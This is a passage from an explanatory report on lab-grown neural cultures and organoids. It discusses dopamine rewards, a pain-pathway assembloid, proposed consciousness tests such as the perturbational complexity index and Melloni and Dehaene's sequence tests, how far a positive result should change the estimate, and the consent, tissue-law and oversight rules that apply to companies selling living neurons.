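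Suppose a culture played better when a pump gave it dopamine after every hit than when it received the same amount at random times. That would show that the cells respond to dopamine and that it helps strengthen useful connections, but not that the culture enjoyed hitting the ball. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still show their usual facial reactions to sweet tastes, which suggests that dopamine matters more for wanting a reward than for liking it. Doctors also use dopamine to raise blood pressure, so its effects on cells need not involve feeling.

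The source of the dopamine matters. When a pump supplies it, the software classifies a hit as good and the tissue receives dopamine as a result. It would be more striking if dopamine neurons inside an assembloid began to fire when a hit became likely and fell silent if the hit never came. The tissue would then contain its own estimate of how well things were going, which would be a rudimentary value system.

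Such a system would make the assembloid a better candidate for consciousness under global workspace theory, which includes evaluation among the systems that share information. It would not show whether anything felt good to the assembloid. Patel and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how to calibrate rewards for living networks and how to decode their internal states.

### The pain-pathway assembloid

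Nociception is the detection and transmission of signals about actual or possible damage to the body. Pain is the unpleasant experience that often results. Nociception can occur without pain, as it does during surgery when a wound keeps sending signals towards the brain even though the anaesthetic has made the patient unconscious.

Kim, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*, set out to reproduce the route that sensory signals take from the skin to the brain, partly to help develop better treatments for pain. They joined four organoids, one each to model the skin's sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus, and the area of cortex that processes touch. Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish*, reports that the result was about a centimetre long and contained nearly 4 million cells.

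The researchers then exposed the sensory organoid to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. The sensory organoid immediately produced waves of activity, and all four organoids became active in synchrony. This showed that the organoids had formed a working circuit, but not that the circuit was in pain.

Much simpler tissue also responds to capsaicin. *Characterization of human iPSC-derived sensory neurons and their functional assessment* reports that cultured sensory neurons fired more within 10 seconds of exposure, while cultured cortical neurons did not respond. A drug that blocked the receptor that detects capsaicin prevented the sensory neurons' response. A flat layer of cortical neurons like DishBrain's would therefore probably not react to capsaicin, whether or not it could feel.

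A neural culture's response to painkillers is weak evidence that it can feel pain. *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory models, describes a flat culture in which a local anaesthetic and an opioid both silenced the neurons. These drugs may just stop cells from firing, so the silence is not evidence that they relieved any pain.

The researchers also altered Nav1.7, a sodium channel found mainly in the sensory neurons. Some people inherit a version that makes them extremely sensitive to pain, while others lack a working version and cannot feel pain. Assembloids with the version that increases pain sensitivity produced more frequent waves. When the researchers disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the synchronised wave through the rest of the circuit disappeared.

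The coordinated wave therefore matches human pain better than the firing of the sensory neurons does. But we would expect the same match if the wave only delivered information that other parts of the brain turn into pain. In that case, blocking the wave could stop the pain even though the wave alone would not produce it.

Sergiu Pașca, who led the work, says that the assembloids do not feel pain because they lack other brain regions needed to make it unpleasant. Kirsty Bannister, a pain researcher at Imperial College London who was not involved, agrees that they "cannot model the pain experience". Sitaraman reports in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish* that Bannister wants to see a model that includes the descending pathway, through which the brain adjusts the signals coming up the spinal cord.

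Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, supports Pașca's reasoning. People with it can recognise that a stimulus is painful without being bothered by it, so the unpleasantness of pain seems to depend on more than the route from the skin to the sensory cortex. This makes it unlikely that the assembloid suffers, but it is weaker evidence that the assembloid has no sensation at all.

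The theories divide over whether the assembloid has any experience, much as they do over other tissue. Under integrated information theory, it could have some. Lamme's theory requires feedback, and the wave that the researchers observed does not qualify because it travelled from the sensory organoid towards the cortex. The assembloid also lacks a brainstem, which some theories require, and has little for a global workspace to broadcast to.

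For patients with chronic pain, the unpleasantness is usually the problem, so medical researchers have a good reason to add the missing regions. If they succeed, they will have a better model of pain, but Pașca's reason for saying that the model feels no pain will no longer apply.

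## How a neural culture could be tested for consciousness

In the KIOS public radio report *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), the bioethicist Alta Charo, like Pașca, appeals to anatomy when she says that the pain-pathway assembloid cannot feel pain. She adds that the pathway alone may make the public think the assembloid suffers. As researchers add the missing parts, they will need to measure something in the tissue itself.

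The two most developed proposals come from research on people who cannot respond. One, the perturbational complexity index, measures how complex the brain's response to a pulse is. The other is a set of eight tests by the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene, published in *Neuron* in November 2026.

### Why the usual methods fail

Most of what scientists know about consciousness depends on asking people. For example, a researcher flashes a picture so briefly that volunteers see it only some of the time, asks whether they saw it, and compares their brain activity when they did and when they did not. When doctors cannot ask, they look at behaviour. Organoids would fail a doctor's examination whether or not they felt anything because, as Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* points out, they have no eyelids to close and no limbs to pull away from something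 painful.

*Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and Duclos, 2023) compares organoids with unresponsive patients, who also show no behavioural signs of consciousness. Some of these patients are conscious. In 2006, British and Belgian researchers asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain activity changed in the same way as healthy volunteers'. That method works only if the patient understands the request, which no culture could.

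The hardest problem is calibration. To find out how often a test is right, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Tests for patients can be checked on healthy people, who can say afterwards whether they were having an experience. No culture has ever been confirmed to be conscious, so nobody can measure how many conscious cultures a test would miss.

Researchers could extend a test for consciousness in small steps, from adults to infants and then to other mammals, checking at each step that it still gives sensible results. Extending it to a neural culture is a much larger step, because a culture has human cells but little else in common with us. A monkey, by contrast, has a brain built on the same plan as ours and behaviour that researchers can compare with the test result.

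A revived animal brain would be a more plausible positive case for calibrating a test. The philosopher Jeantine Lunshof told Scientific American that the amount of thinking a recently killed pig's brain could do is "for sure not zero". But reviving a brain for this purpose might cause the suffering that the test was meant to help prevent.

### The perturbational complexity index

Marcello Massimini and colleagues designed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) so that patients would not have to see, hear or do anything. It takes five steps:

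1. **Stimulate.** A magnetic coil against the head sends a brief pulse into one patch of cortex. The researchers repeat this a hundred times or more.
2. **Record.** About 60 electrodes on the scalp pick up the response over the next few hundred milliseconds. The researchers average the trials and estimate which areas of cortex were active.
3. **Simplify.** For every area and every moment, software writes a 1 if the activity clearly exceeds its level before the pulse and a 0 if it does not.
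4. **Compress.** A compression program measures how much the resulting grid of 0s and 1s repeats itself.
5. **Score.** A formula adjusts the result for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s.

The compression step is easiest to follow with short strings. The program reads from the left and starts a new piece each time it completes a stretch that it has not met before:

0101010101010101 → 0 | 1 | 01010101010101 (3 pieces)

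0001101001000101 → 0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101 (6 pieces)

Both strings have 16 digits, but the program needs twice as many pieces for the second. If c is the number of pieces for the whole grid and L is the number of entries in it, then:

PCI = c log₂L / (L × H)

H is the entropy of the digits, which is 1 when 0s and 1s are equally common and falls towards 0 as one becomes much more common than the other. Dividing by H stops a response from scoring higher just because more of the grid is active. For a large grid, a random pattern scores close to 1 and a very regular one close to 0.

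In deep sleep, the pulse typically sets off one large, simple wave. The wave either stays near the coil or spreads in much the same form everywhere, so the grid compresses well. In someone awake, different areas respond in different ways at different moments, so the grid compresses badly. Averaging over many trials removes activity unrelated to the pulse, so random noise in the brain does not raise the score much.

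Massimini's group calibrated the index on 150 people whose state they could establish. The sample included healthy volunteers who were awake, asleep or under anaesthetic, and patients with brain injuries who could communicate. The group counted volunteers as conscious if they were unresponsive but later reported dreams, including vivid ones under ketamine. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

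The group then tested patients who could not communicate. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off. Nine of 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state also scored above it. These nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about some of them. Even in humans, then, the index cannot be calibrated for some of the patients who most need a test.

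### Moving the index to a dish

*Cerebral organoids* (Lavazza and Massimini, 2018) suggested that researchers could in principle use the perturbational complexity index on organoids. The procedure transfers fairly easily because an electrode replaces the magnetic coil, a multielectrode array replaces the scalp electrodes, and the compression program works on any grid of 0s and 1s.

The score's meaning does not transfer as easily. A high score in a person reflects varied communication between areas of cortex several centimetres apart, whereas in a dish it reflects differences between cells a fraction of a millimetre apart. The score in a dish also depends on how many electrodes the chip has, how long each time step lasts and how the researchers define a response. A flat culture on a CL1, with about 60 usable electrodes, and an organoid on a high-density array could therefore get different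 scores for technical reasons. The cut-off of 0.31 has no known meaning for either.

Repeated pulses can also weaken the tissue's response, an effect that *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) describes as "repeated-stimulation depression". An average over hundreds of pulses could then mix stronger early responses with weaker later ones. Wang and colleagues add that electrical activity in organoids depends heavily on the procedure and is hard for other laboratories to reproduce. A cut-off that works in one laboratory might therefore not work in another.

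An experiment on slices of ferret cortex shows another difficulty. In 2018, Mattia D'Andola, Massimini and colleagues adapted the index for these slices, which on their own fall into a slow rhythm like deep sleep. When the researchers added chemicals that pushed the slices towards more wakeful activity, the response became more complex.

This suggests that the index measures something real about how cortical tissue works, even outside the body. Few people would conclude that the slices became conscious. It is more plausible that a brain needs to respond in a complex way to be conscious, but that tissue can do so without being conscious. In that case, a low score would be stronger evidence against consciousness than a high score would be for it, at least on theories that tie consciousness to the cortex.

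### What other measurements show

The best-known measurement of this kind found a resemblance between organoid activity and the EEGs of preterm babies. Cleber Trujillo and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had trained a statistical model to estimate a preterm baby's age from features of the EEG, then applied it to organoids. In older organoids, the model's estimates rose with the age of the tissue, but the model had been trained only to estimate age, not to detect consciousness.

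In slides from the Allen Institute, the neuroscientist Christof Koch compares the organoids' activity to burst suppression, in which bursts alternate with near silence. Doctors see this pattern in adults under deep anaesthesia and in some comas. Scientific American reports that some researchers also doubt that a preterm baby's brain activity is complex enough to count as conscious. As of 2020, Koch saw no reason to believe that organoids were conscious "in any meaningful sense", although he supports integrated information theory, which attributes consciousness to them more readily than most theories do.

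A newer review, *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, presents network synchrony, oscillations and information entropy as "quantifiable metrics for proto-conscious states", but it is unclear why these would indicate consciousness. Neurons synchronise strongly during many seizures in which people lose consciousness, and random noise has high entropy.

Entropy could easily mislead as a measure of consciousness. In DishBrain, the cultures' firing had lower entropy while they played Pong than while they rested. If higher entropy meant more consciousness, the cultures would have been more conscious at rest than during the game.

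### What Melloni and Dehaene propose

Melloni works at Ruhr University Bochum and Dehaene at the Collège de France in Paris. In the Bochum university's account of their paper (Weiler, 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*), Melloni says she does not think present organoids are conscious. She thinks future ones could conceivably be, because the technology is developing quickly, and she wants researchers to work out now how to test for consciousness.

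Their proposal relies on the brain's ability to learn a pattern and notice when something breaks it. In their example, someone who hears "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" many times comes to expect a "bu" after four "ba"s. If the next sequence is "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba", the listener notices that something is wrong, even though the last sound is the same as the four before it.

A brain can distinguish "ba" from "bu" without being aware of the difference. The response to the final "ba" is more interesting, because that sound is unexpected only to a listener who has learned the whole sequence.

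According to 5-tv.ru's *Научат думать?*, a Russian news report on the paper, the eight tests differ in difficulty and use electrical pulses in place of sounds. Researchers would repeat a sequence of pulses to give the tissue a chance to learn it, then change the order and record whether the tissue's activity changed. It would be especially important to find out whether the tissue responds to the absence of an expected pulse as well as to a new one. Each test would require a certain level of processing, and researchers associate some of these processes with consciousness in people.

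In 2015, Dehaene and his colleagues distinguished five levels of knowledge about a sequence, which suggest how sequences can become harder to learn. The first is knowing which item tends to follow another and when. The second is grouping items into chunks, and the third is knowing each item's position. The fourth is knowing an abstract pattern, such as "two the same, then a different one", which people can recognise even in new sounds. The fifth is knowing nested structures like those of grammar. A culture might manage the first level with little more than short-lived changes in its connections, but an abstract pattern would require it to respond in the same way when the pattern was delivered through different sets of electrodes.

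### Turning syllables into pulses

The syllable example comes from a test that Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues introduced in 2009 for people with brain injuries. In healthy listeners, a sound that differs from the ones just before it causes an early electrical response, which can also occur in unconscious patients. A break in the overall pattern causes a later, more widespread response. The researchers found this later response only in people who were aware of the pattern, and not in volunteers who were busy with another task.

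An electrical version could use one electrode, A, for "ba" and another, B, for "bu". The original test used two kinds of block, which would look like this in a dish:

| Block | About 80% of sequences | About 20% of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A B | A A A A A |
| 2 | A A A A A | A A A A B |

Let R₁ and R₂ be the number of spikes after the last pulse of a sequence in blocks 1 and 2. The response to a broken pattern is then:

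G = ½[R₁(AAAAA) − R₂(AAAAA)] + ½[R₂(AAAAB) − R₁(AAAAB)]

Each bracket compares a sequence when it is rare with the same sequence when it is common. Suppose the cells near A tire after four pulses, so that in every block a fifth pulse on A produces 20 spikes and a fresh pulse on B produces 50. The culture responds much more strongly to the change from A to B, but G is zero because each sequence produces the same response whether it is rare or common. If the culture had learned the pattern and fired 10 extra spikes whenever a sequence broke it, G would be 10.

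This design removes fatigue within a sequence, but not fatigue that builds up over a whole block. Electrode B delivers four times as many pulses in block 1 as in block 2. If that lowers the response to B from 50 spikes to 40 in block 1, while the response to A stays at 20, then:

G = ½[20 − 20] + ½[50 − 40] = 5

If the cells were more fatigued in one block than in the other, the culture would appear to have detected a broken pattern even though it had not. This is a realistic worry because organoids' responses weaken under repeated stimulation.

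Researchers could avoid the problem by making the rare sequence a rearrangement of the common one, such as AAABA instead of AAAAB, so that each electrode delivers the same number of pulses in every sequence. They could also leave out the last pulse. If the culture fires when that pulse was due, it cannot be responding to a less-used electrode, and the chip cannot be recording the pulse itself as a spike.

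However, even a retina in a dish, with no brain attached, can respond to a missing pulse. When an experimenter shows a salamander or mouse retina a series of regular flashes and then stops, some of its cells fire at about the time the next flash was due. Hardly anyone thinks these isolated retinas are conscious.

### Cultures can already do the easy parts

In 2003, Danny Eytan, Naama Brenner and Shimon Marom showed that cultured neurons can respond differently to rare and frequent stimuli. They stimulated networks of rat cortical neurons at two sites, one often and the other rarely. The networks responded less and less to the frequent pulses and more strongly to the rare ones. The increase appeared only when the frequent pulses were also present, so the response to one site depended on stimulation at the other.

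Slices of rat cortex can also learn time intervals. After researchers stimulated slices for hours with pairs of events separated by a fixed interval, the slices' activity following a single pulse reflected that interval.

Groups of organoids may do better. Starr (2026) reports in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* that three connected human organoids learned something that others could not. Duenki and Ikeuchi describe "sequence-specific entrainment" in loops of several organoids, in which the network's activity came to follow particular sequences.

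These experiments suggest what the lower levels of the test proposed by Melloni and Dehaene might be, though none of them is that test. A flat layer of rat neurons could probably pass a test that required only a stronger response to a rare stimulus. Such a test is still useful for checking that the equipment works and the tissue is healthy, but passing it should hardly change anyone's view about consciousness.

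### What a pass would mean

According to 5-tv.ru, if an organoid gave the characteristic responses in several of the tests, researchers would have grounds to study its cognitive abilities further. The title of Weiler's article makes a considerably stronger claim, that there is a way to test whether organoids are conscious.

The modest version is easier to defend, because passing the tests counts as evidence of consciousness mainly on a theory like global workspace theory, of which Dehaene is a leading advocate. On that theory, a break in a pattern becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. On other theories, passing all eight tests would not prove that a culture has experiences, and failing them all would not rule it out.

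The theory behind each proposal has also had mixed results. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared Dehaene's theory with integrated information theory, which inspired the complexity index. They showed pictures to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Some of the results matched the theories' predictions, but others contradicted central claims of both. Dehaene, Melloni and Tononi all co-wrote the paper. The complexity index can still work on people if the theory behind it is wrong, because it was calibrated on people. There is no such calibration for neurons in a dish, so a test on them depends far more on the theory being right.

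Another objection is that popular experiments on consciousness also disrupt the brain's general ability to process information, according to a paper described by Neuroscience News. If an experiment disrupts both, researchers cannot tell whether their measurement tracks consciousness or information processing. The paper's criticism extends to claims about organoids.

The pattern test may measure memory rather than consciousness. Sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury can all abolish the late response to a broken pattern, but they also make it harder for the brain to hold a sequence in memory. Another group has reported that some patients in a coma did respond to broken patterns, and Dehaene's group replied that those patients might have been detecting simpler statistical regularities. Specialists who disagree about what the response means in a human brain will find it harder to agree about an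 organoid.

Even a perfect test for consciousness would only partly answer the moral question. Neither the complexity index nor a response to a broken pattern measures valence (whether an experience feels good or bad), so a culture might pass these tests and have only neutral experiences.

### How a system could pass without experience

A few lines of code could pass the syllable test. The program would store the last hundred sequences, find the most common one, and signal whenever a new sequence differed from it. It could respond to a missing pulse in the same way. Few people would think this program had experiences, so the test can be evidence of consciousness only if it relies on something besides the correct response.

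Supporters can reply that a person's response matters because of how the brain produces it, and that an organoid made of human neurons is more likely to produce it in a similar way. This is reasonable, but less convincing for a trained culture. An untrained organoid that noticed an abstract pattern would have developed the ability by itself, as an infant does. If an engineer had spent weeks rewarding a culture for noticing patterns, the training would explain its success whether or not the culture felt anything.

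Training can distort the results of a consciousness test, especially in commercial cultures. Feedback like DishBrain's already exposes the tissue to both predictable and unpredictable pulses. A culture trained this way for a long time might do well on a test of predictability simply because of that training. A company that wanted to avoid finding signs of consciousness could also train out the responses the test measures or select cultures that fail it, which is as easy as selecting cultures that pass.

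As in the Doom demonstration, a successful result could also come from software that learns rather than from the tissue. To guard against this, researchers would have to fix the encoder and decoder before the test, use patterns unlike any used in the culture's training, and run the same test on a fixed model of the culture's responses.

### What a positive result is worth

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a culture is conscious. A test detects 80 per cent of conscious cultures, but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The probability that the culture is conscious after a positive result is:

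(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cultures are conscious. The test would flag 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 that are not conscious, so only 8 of the 107 cultures that tested positive would be conscious. A negative result would lower the probability that a culture is conscious from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

Changing the assumptions makes a large difference:

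| Chance before the test | Conscious cultures detected | Others wrongly flagged | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 10% | 0.08% | 0.002% |

Reducing false positives is therefore very valuable, and researchers could start by running the test on active tissue that most people think is unconscious, such as retinas or isolated pieces of spinal cord. If none of 30 independent samples passed, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate for that kind of tissue was below 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 samples, again with none passing. Testing chips without cells would not be enough, because they would fail almost any test, including one that often passes unconscious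 tissue.

There is no similar way to estimate what share of conscious cultures a test detects. The 80 per cent in the table would have to come from human patients or from a theory. If the true figure were 20 per cent, a negative result would lower the probability of consciousness only from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, so a company should not treat a negative result as proof that its cultures feel nothing.

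Passing several tests helps only if they can go wrong for different reasons. Passing a second test with the same error rates would raise the probability that a culture is conscious from 7.5 per cent to about 39 per cent if the two tests' errors were independent. But all eight of Melloni and Dehaene's tests use sequences of pulses, and a network that predicts well but has no conscious experience might pass most of them. Combining a sequence test with the complexity index and a search for structures such as a working brainstem would be more informative, since these depend on different theories. Repeating one test on a hundred cultures from the same batch would mainly show that the batch responds consistently.

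A 7.5 per cent probability of consciousness can still change what someone should do. Under a simple rule, a protection is worthwhile if its burden is smaller than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. A protection whose burden is a twentieth of the harm is therefore worthwhile above 5 per cent. It would fail the rule at 1 per cent but pass after a positive result raised the probability to 7.5 per cent. If only one conscious culture in five could have unpleasant experiences, the probability of suffering would be 1.5 per cent, and the same protection would no longer be worthwhile. A much less burdensome one would be, such as replacing the random noise after each wrong answer with silence while researchers repeat the test.

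## Which rules reach a company that sells living neurons

A provider of neural cultures could respond to a culture's wrong answers with silence instead of noise, or log every pulse its cultures receive, but it has to do so only if a law, a funder or a contract requires it. Several laws apply, but only to parts of the business, such as its use of blood donors, cell lines and electrical equipment, and its disposal of biological waste.

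Suppose a volunteer gives a blood sample. A company turns the cells into a stem cell line, grows neurons from the line on a chip, sells the chip or rents it to a customer abroad, and destroys the culture six months later.

### From a blood sample to a product

Tissue law protects the donor fairly well, but the protection weakens once a laboratory has changed the cells. The table lists the main binding tissue rules for the first three steps. Tissue law in Australia varies by state, so the Australian entry is for Victoria, where Cortical Labs has its headquarters.

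| | Donation | Cell line and neurons | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (Victoria) | Human Tissue Act 1982 governs consent | The Act covers substances extracted from the body, which lab-grown neurons arguably are not | Restricts trade in tissue, with an exception for some processed tissue |
| Singapore | Human Biomedical Research Act 2015 requires consent and ethics review for health research | Excludes material that a laboratory has substantially altered and nobody can trace to a donor | Bans trade in human tissue, but not in the excluded material |
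| United States | Common Rule requires consent and review, mainly for federally funded research | Does not cover cells that researchers cannot link to a donor | No general federal ban on selling cell lines for research |
| United Kingdom | Human Tissue Act 2004 generally requires consent (Scotland has its own Act) | Excludes anything created outside the body | Bans commercial dealing only in material for transplants |
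| European Union | Mostly national law, because EU tissue law covers cells meant for patients | National law, plus data protection if the donor is identifiable | Mostly national law |

The British Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act 2004 after scandals over hospitals that had kept organs without proper consent. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, explains in *Neural Organoids* that legislators then had no reason to think about organoids, so the Act does not cover them. It does not cover flat layers of neurons either. A company that buys an anonymous cell line from a supplier may therefore never have to deal with a donor or tissue law.

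Research ethics committees fill some of the gap, but they often work under guidelines rather than statutes. Australian universities follow a National Statement on human research because their public funding depends on it. A private company that spends its own money and has no university partner doesn't face this funding pressure.

Other binding laws apply to the product, but they protect workers, customers and the environment rather than the culture. Biosafety rules may cover neurons that a laboratory has genetically modified, for example by adding the gene NGN2. Electrical safety rules cover the hardware.

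Donors rarely have a claim on profits from their cells. In 1990, the California Supreme Court held that John Moore did not own the cells his doctor had used to develop a valuable cell line, though he could sue the doctor for not telling him about the plan. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a different legal theory, unjust enrichment, may eventually change this. Henrietta Lacks's family sued Thermo Fisher on that theory for selling products made with her cells, and the company settled in 2023.

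Patent law could in principle discourage some products. *Ethical, legal and social aspects of human cerebral organoids and their governance* (Pichl, Ranisch and colleagues, 2023) explains that inventors can patent today's organoids in the European Union and the United States. European law refuses patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality, and the paper suggests that some uses of a future organoid that could suffer might fall under this exclusion. A company without a patent can still sell the product, but it can't stop rivals from copying it.

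### Remote use and destruction

None of the five jurisdictions has a statute that specifies which signals a customer may send to a culture. When the Dresden group rented a CL1, the researchers were in Germany and the cells were in Australia, and neither country had a law limiting how long the four-second "punishment" signal could last. The limits came from the machine's software, any terms in the rental contract and the researchers' judgement.

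The law becomes more definite again at disposal. Rules on biological or clinical waste typically require a laboratory to disinfect or incinerate human cells, in case they carry an infection. These rules don't cover why the company destroyed the culture, what condition it was in or whether anyone had noticed unusual activity. The most detailed rules about the cells themselves therefore apply at the start and end of the process, and they are meant to protect people rather than the culture.

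### Neither a person nor an animal

American human-subject rules don't protect cultured human neurons. The rules define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or samples, which includes the cell donor but not the culture.

Animal-welfare law does not cover cultured neurons either. British and EU rules on animal experiments protect living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. A dish of human or mouse neurons falls outside these rules because it is not an animal, although they do cover the mouse that supplied the cells. The legal scholar Hank Greely told Prabhune (2025), in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, that "there's no regulatory setup that's looking at the organoids as organoids."

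These definitions depend on what kind of organism something is, so no experimental result could bring a culture under them. Even if a company's cultures passed every test for consciousness, its legal duties to them would stay the same until a legislature changed the law.

Courts are unlikely to protect cultured neurons. Pichl and colleagues discuss Happy, an elephant who lived without a companion at the Bronx Zoo. According to the legal scholar Joshua Jowitt, the New York courts accepted that she had a moral claim to better treatment but refused to enforce it, because the law divides everything into persons and things and an elephant is not a person. The case for a culture would be much weaker, because Happy's capacity to suffer was not in serious doubt.

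Pichl and colleagues report an argument that Germany would have to amend its constitution before it could limit research for an organoid's own sake. The constitution protects freedom of science, which the state may restrict only for the sake of other constitutional interests. Those interests include animal protection but not the protection of organoids. The argument is about science, so a company that rents out cultures for games would have more trouble relying on it.

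### What the advisory bodies say

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the guidelines that laboratories use most. The current edition dates from 2021, and a 2025 update mainly concerned embryo models. The guidelines sort research by how much review it needs. Pichl and colleagues place organoid research in category 1A, which is exempt from specialised oversight. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, describes the requirement as reporting without mandatory review. On either reading, a laboratory can make an organoid in a dish as complex as it likes without a specialist committee's approval.

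The society sees no evidence that organoids are conscious or feel pain, and its guidelines have no category for commercial computing. The guidelines still influence universities because funders and journals expect researchers to comply, but a company that needs neither grants nor publications can ignore them.

Heidt notes in *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models* that the US National Academies released their report on organoids, transplants and chimeras (animals with human cells) on 8 April 2021. The committee thought it extremely unlikely that organoids would become aware or feel pain in the foreseeable future, and advised revisiting the question as the models grew more complex. But the Academies write such reports only when someone pays for them, so they may never publish a second edition that considers rented cultures.

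The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, whose recommendations Ishida and colleagues wrote up, met in Singapore in November 2024. The group thinks present organoids very probably lack sentience. If later ones became plausible candidates for sentience, it would have experiments on them reviewed roughly as animal experiments are now. It opposes an outright ban, partly because researchers already harm mice, which are certainly sentient, when they can justify it, and it would be inconsistent to forbid work on an organoid that only might be sentient.

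Ishida and colleagues say little about commercial computing because they chose to settle the basic questions first. This is a reasonable way to organise a paper, but computing was the application closest to the market, and the group had the expertise to examine it in depth. One author, Brett Kagan, works at Cortical Labs, which had announced a data centre in the same city with its partners a month before the paper appeared.

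Sergiu Pașca, Hank Greely and 15 co-authors argued in *Science* in November 2025 that occasional reports were no longer enough and that the field needed a continuing international process. At the Asilomar meeting that month, scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers discussed what such a process might look like. They agreed that it should monitor the field, bring people together, write practical guidance, support local review committees and involve the public.

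Participants did not agree on who should run the new oversight body. Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* quotes Greely's impression that there was no "obvious consensus" on what the oversight should be, or even on what "looking at" the field meant. The working groups generally preferred guidance to binding regulation. Some participants thought the new body should be ready to recommend regulation if guidance failed, but not become a regulator itself.

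Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference discussed computing more than the other bodies did. They asked whether it requires separate consent, what moral status a combination of organoid and machine might have, and how to think about creating and destroying neural tissue just to compute with it. Sceptics questioned whether the technology met any real need. The report calls these questions "largely theoretical", although companies were already selling and renting cultures when the participants met. That description is fair for the moral status of a sophisticated hybrid, but disposing of rented cultures is already routine.

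The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' working group reached a similar view for Britain in May 2026. It found no current need for statutory protection and called new legislation premature and disproportionate, but wanted the government to keep the question under review. It also recommended an alliance to write shared guidance for public and private research. On 29 October, the Council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026) announced the alliance, whose members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the regulator of animal experiments.

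The alliance is the most promising of these efforts for this question because it plans to cover consent, animal welfare and what "sentience" means for neural organoids, including those combined with computers. It has not yet published guidance, and having regulators as members does not give it their legal powers.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology released guidelines specifically for organoids on 29 April 2025, according to *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines define tiers of risk and set special requirements for brain organoids, but many operational details remain undefined.

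Nearly all of this advice is about organoids, but the CL1 contains a flat layer of cells. The Nuffield group's definition requires tissue that organises itself, so a strict reading could exclude the CL1, the best-known commercial product. The definition would clearly cover FinalSpark's organoids. Ishida and colleagues point out that flat cultures and organoids lie on a spectrum, which is a good reason to base rules on what a culture contains and does rather than on its shape.

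### Asking donors about computing

In 2026, a group of researchers proposed in *Nature* that scientists should change how they obtain cells for biocomputing. Most donors gave cells for medical or biological research under broad consent, which lets researchers use a sample in future studies that nobody has yet planned. According to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*, a news report on the article, they list three options in order of preference:

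1. Create new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
2. If that is not possible, ask earlier donors to consent again.
3. If neither is feasible, let an independent ethics committee decide whether researchers may use the existing samples.

They also want independent committees that specialise in biocomputing to review the projects themselves.

A company should be able to create new cell lines easily, since one willing donor can supply cells for many machines. Hon Weng Chong has already used his own cells for the Doom culture. A research group with years of results from an older line has a better excuse for keeping it, because cells from a new donor may behave differently and make comparisons harder.

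Laboratories often cannot recontact earlier donors because they removed the donors' names to protect their privacy. The committee then has to decide without knowing what the donor would have wanted, and it should not assume that most would agree. In one Japanese survey, 36 per cent of participants declined broad consent once they learned that researchers might use their cells to make brain organoids, and that question did not involve selling computers.

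People may object to computing for reasons that do not apply to medicine. At Asilomar, participants mentioned religious or moral objections to "artificial life" and to hybrids of humans and machines. Someone might gladly help researchers study dementia but not want their neurons used for fraud detection. The *Neural Organoids* recommendations would require consent forms to mention organoid uses that people can "realistically" foresee, which now include computing.

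Even a detailed consent form goes out of date. Zhao and colleagues describe a stem cell line that a laboratory makes to model the heart and later uses to grow brain tissue. One remedy is dynamic consent, in which donors use a website or phone app to see how researchers are using their cells and change their permission. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (2025) notes that current regulations do not address donors' wish to stay involved. The law professor Nita Farahany favours continuing governance over broad consent and suggests advisory panels that could include patients' families.

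Withdrawing consent is harder once a donor's cells have been sold as products. If a donor changes her mind after a company has shipped 200 cultures, the company can stop growing new ones from her cells. It is less clear whether it must recall the 200, and customers' results will remain either way. The company and the donor should agree in a contract, before the first sale, on what happens if she withdraws.

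The Nature proposal deserves support, but it protects donors rather than cultures. If a culture could suffer, its donor's consent would not make the suffering acceptable, just as a breeder's permission does not make it acceptable to hurt a dog.

### Products and guidance, side by side

| Date | Commercial milestone | Governance milestone |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2021 | | National Academies report; ISSCR guidelines |
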